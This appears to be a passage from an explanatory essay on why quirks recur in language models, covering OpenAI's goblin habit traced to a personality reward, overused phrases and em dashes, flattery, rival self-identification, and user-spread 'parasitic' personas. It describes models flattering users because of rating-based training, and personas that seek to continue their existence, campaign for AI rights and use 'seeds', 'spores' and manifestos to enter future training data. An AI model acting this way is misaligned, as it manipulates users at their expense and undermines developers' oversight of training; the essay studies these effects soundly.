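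Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that they were concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The theory of curated loops describes this kind of selection.

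Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. Training had apparently changed something that the model used in both settings. The owl preference studied by Vo and colleagues was much more closely tied to the system prompt used in training. The creature-word habit also included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

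OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin habit, so the habit persisted rather than coming back after removal. The attempt to remove it came too late to test whether it would return. The habit may have persisted because of the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but the reward may also have been in use for part of the model's training. To separate these two possible causes, OpenAI would have to train four versions of the model, with and without the reward and with and without those examples.

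As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which allows such mentions only when they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it. Someone who counted goblins only in ordinary Codex sessions could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had lost the habit.

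Outside evidence was mixed. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, uses no such instruction and reported that creature words had become more common over successive GPT models. But the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests in which GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, even in response to ten open-ended questions about fantasy and adventure. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times.

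The post took this as evidence that the habit was not an accident of feedback training, but OpenAI later attributed it to a reward. Direct questions about creatures are a poor test for a habit of using creatures as metaphors. After one commenter asked for a wry sense of humor in ChatGPT's settings and told GPT-5.5 that the goblins were welcome, goblins appeared in every other turn.

Counts of creature words in later models should show whether the removal worked, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any for GPT-5.6 or later models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". Its sample prompt for reducing stock phrases lists "delve", "leverage" and contrasts of the form "X, not Y", but no creatures. Their absence is weak evidence that the removal worked, because the list only gives examples.

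### Stock phrases and punctuation

The goblins belonged to one company. Other habits appear in models from many companies, which makes them better candidates for a shared leaning.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had models write fiction and divided how often they used each word or phrase by how often it appears in human text. For each of 67 models, they listed the 120 most overused words and the 40 most overused three-word phrases, ignoring very common words. "Flickered" was on the lists of 66 models, and "voice barely whisper", as in "her voice was barely above a whisper", was on the lists of 46. One Mistral model wrote that phrase 62 times across 96 prompts.

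The phrases are better evidence than the single words because they were compared with human text that was mostly fiction, while the words were compared with a general list of English word frequencies. Against that list, "nodded", "grinned" and "whispered" would rank high in almost any novel. The prompts matter too. "Containment" and "addendum" were on about three-quarters of the lists, perhaps because some prompts asked for horror stories written as laboratory files.

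Punctuation shows a similar pattern. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models from 11 developers on 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts. Every model used far more em dashes than people did in any of four collections of human writing.

| Writing | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Human collections, lowest to highest | 0 to 0.041 |
| Model averages, lowest to highest | 1.5 to 16.5 |

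The human writing consisted of old office emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages. People writing these had little reason to look for a character that most keyboards lack. Models also learn from books and edited journalism, which contain many more em dashes, so pretraining text may explain why all the models use the dash. The elevenfold difference between models is harder to explain this way, since they presumably learned from much of the same text, so each developer's later training probably matters.

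Well-known habits can also fade. In the same tests, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier study by Juzek and Ward, which identified 21 words that models overused in scientific abstracts and found preference training a plausible contributor. The decline of "delve" suggests that developers' own training can outweigh the influence of web text. If web text were the main cause, we would expect the word to persist, because the web now contains so much model-written text. But the tests used emails, and models might still overuse "delve" in scientific papers.

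Distillation could explain why two companies' models share an odd expression. In September 2026, users on a Chinese forum attributed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's strange wording to distillation, but Wu and colleagues call this speculation. Distillation can explain a phrase that most models overuse only if most of those models learned from related teachers, perhaps indirectly through web pages. Paech and colleagues found that models from the same family overuse similar expressions, but such models usually share pretraining data and reward models as well as teachers, so the finding doesn't show whether distillation is the cause.

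Testing a model at each stage of its training would narrow down the cause of a habit. If the pretrained version already overuses a phrase, the likely source is the pretraining text. If the phrase becomes common during SFT, the likely source is the example answers, and if it becomes common during preference optimization, the likely source is the ratings. Few companies release all those versions, although the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 would allow such a test. Comparing successive releases is harder because Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models, and because a company can change a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did in September 2026, three days after launch.

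### What happens when developers remove a phrase

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid up to 8,000 overused expressions. Wherever the model was about to write one, training made its first token less probable and several alternatives more probable. This removed about 90% of the listed expressions with little loss of writing quality.

The software searches for overused expressions again after the initial ban, because new ones can emerge once the old ones are banned. Whether the trait has returned depends on how it is defined. The model may have stopped using "voice barely above a whisper" but still tend to use stock phrases in general. In that case, the recurring trait would be a tendency toward a type of expression, whose exact wording can change.

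*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found a limit to such training. All 20 models tested used the most common Spanish phrase for introducing a turn in the middle of a story, and 19 used its French counterpart. A Gemma model trained with Paech and colleagues' method repeated its English story openings about half as much as before, but its Spanish habit was unchanged. The training evidently did not remove a general tendency toward clichés across languages. Nobody seems to have trained another model on such a model's stories to see which phrases come back.

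### Flattery

Similar training is a stronger explanation for flattery. Cheng and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Wu and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with 2,405 participants also showed why the habit might persist. People preferred assistants that validated them and trusted those assistants more, even though the advice made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

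Training on user ratings could make models more approving than the people in the comparison. Copying human writing would not do so by itself, even though it contains plenty of flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views, so companies that train on such ratings would push their models in the same direction, even if no model learned from another's text.

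Developers can reduce such habits, at least by their own measures. On Anthropic's 10-point scale for excessive praise, agreement and apology, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The scores come from roughly 4,000 automated tests per model and do not measure how often either model flatters people in ordinary use.

### Models that give a rival's name

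Users have also noticed released models identifying themselves as another company's product. Distillation is a plausible cause, since a teacher model's answers may include its name. Distillation caused this mistake in the open replication of the Gemini experiments, and a simple name filter prevented it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filters work better on precise facts than on general tendencies.

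A wrong name does not prove that a company distilled a rival's model. The web contains many quoted conversations in which chatbots introduce themselves, and a model that has learned little about its own identity may give the name it has seen most often. If the model already gave the rival's name before SFT, the mistake probably came from pretraining text. A correct name does not rule out distillation either, because a developer can filter out the teacher's name and keep the rest of its answers, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

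### Personas that spread through users

Some writers think whole personas, the characters a chatbot can adopt, now spread as replicators. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) is based on hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands. In a typical case, a user reports having "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT. The account then fills with long texts about spirals, recursion and consciousness, mostly written by the chatbot.

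These personas can spread in several ways. Users post "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer files that describe a particular persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. The stated purpose of many of the manifestos is to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) treats this as a problem in the biology of parasites. It argues that the underlying pattern of information is the replicator, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be kind and sincere while the pattern spreads at the user's expense.

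It uses this to predict how harmful different personas will be. A persona that depends on a long private relationship lasts only if its user stays well enough to keep returning, so selection should favor milder forms. One that spreads through training data depends on the user only until the text is online, so more harmful forms could survive. Personas that turn users into evangelists should fall somewhere in between, since a visibly unwell person may persuade fewer people but attract more attention.

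The post also predicts that distinct strains will appear within about a year, each suited to a different way of spreading. Behaviors that help a persona spread, such as seeking to continue its existence and campaigning for AI rights, should last longer than decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If companies suppress these personas, better-disguised ones should replace them. The post acknowledges that if the personas still looked alike in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection. It is now late 2026, but nobody appears to have published the systematic counts needed to check.

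A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation, that the model produces the persona without copying it from anywhere. Vague spiritual prose is common in training text, and some users find it highly engaging. Training that rewards engagement or approval could teach a model to write such prose whenever a conversation turns toward spiritual topics. On this view, the personas resemble one another because the same model keeps producing them.

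The timing supports this objection. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on March 27. The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, which had been available since May 2024. A change in the model explains such a jump better than gradual spread from user to user. Lopez also connects these personas with the "spiritual bliss" state, which copies of Claude reached without any seed.

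The evidence for copying is weaker. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. But a seed usually describes or evokes the persona it is meant to produce, so the model may just have followed instructions. By Boudry's test, a seed is not fully copied if it triggers a character the model could already play.

Lopez also gave several models a message written in emoji and other symbols and asked what it meant. Most answers touched on freedom of thought, but Kimi K2 read the message partly as practical advice about taking notes, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. She judged the accuracy "rather poor". Symbols like these could hardly carry the details of a persona from one model to another, but a spore in plain words can, because users copy and paste the file exactly and the next model only has to act on it.

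Copying and spontaneous emergence can also work together. Suppose a model produces 100 new personas a month without any outside prompt, and each persona, however it arose, leads to half of another one on average. The total approaches

100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200 new personas a month,

half of them spread by users. If a new model stopped producing them spontaneously, the number would halve with each round of spreading until none were left. Only if each persona led to more than one other would they keep growing on their own, as a successful replicator does.

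OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which provides a rough test. If the personas depended on that model's tendencies, new cases should have become rare. Observers have the impression that there are fewer, but this is weaker evidence than a count, and any decline may also be due to users losing interest or moving to private forums.

The spread of personas through training data is the route closest to distillation, and it would need a different test. A developer could train one model on web text that includes the manifestos and another on the same text without them. If both models talked about spirals or consciousness, that would suggest a shared leaning. Arbitrary details, such as a name or symbol that one persona invented, would be evidence of copying if they appeared only in the model trained on the manifestos. *Persona Parasitology* recommends filtering this material out of training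 data, so a developer that follows the advice would already have the second model.
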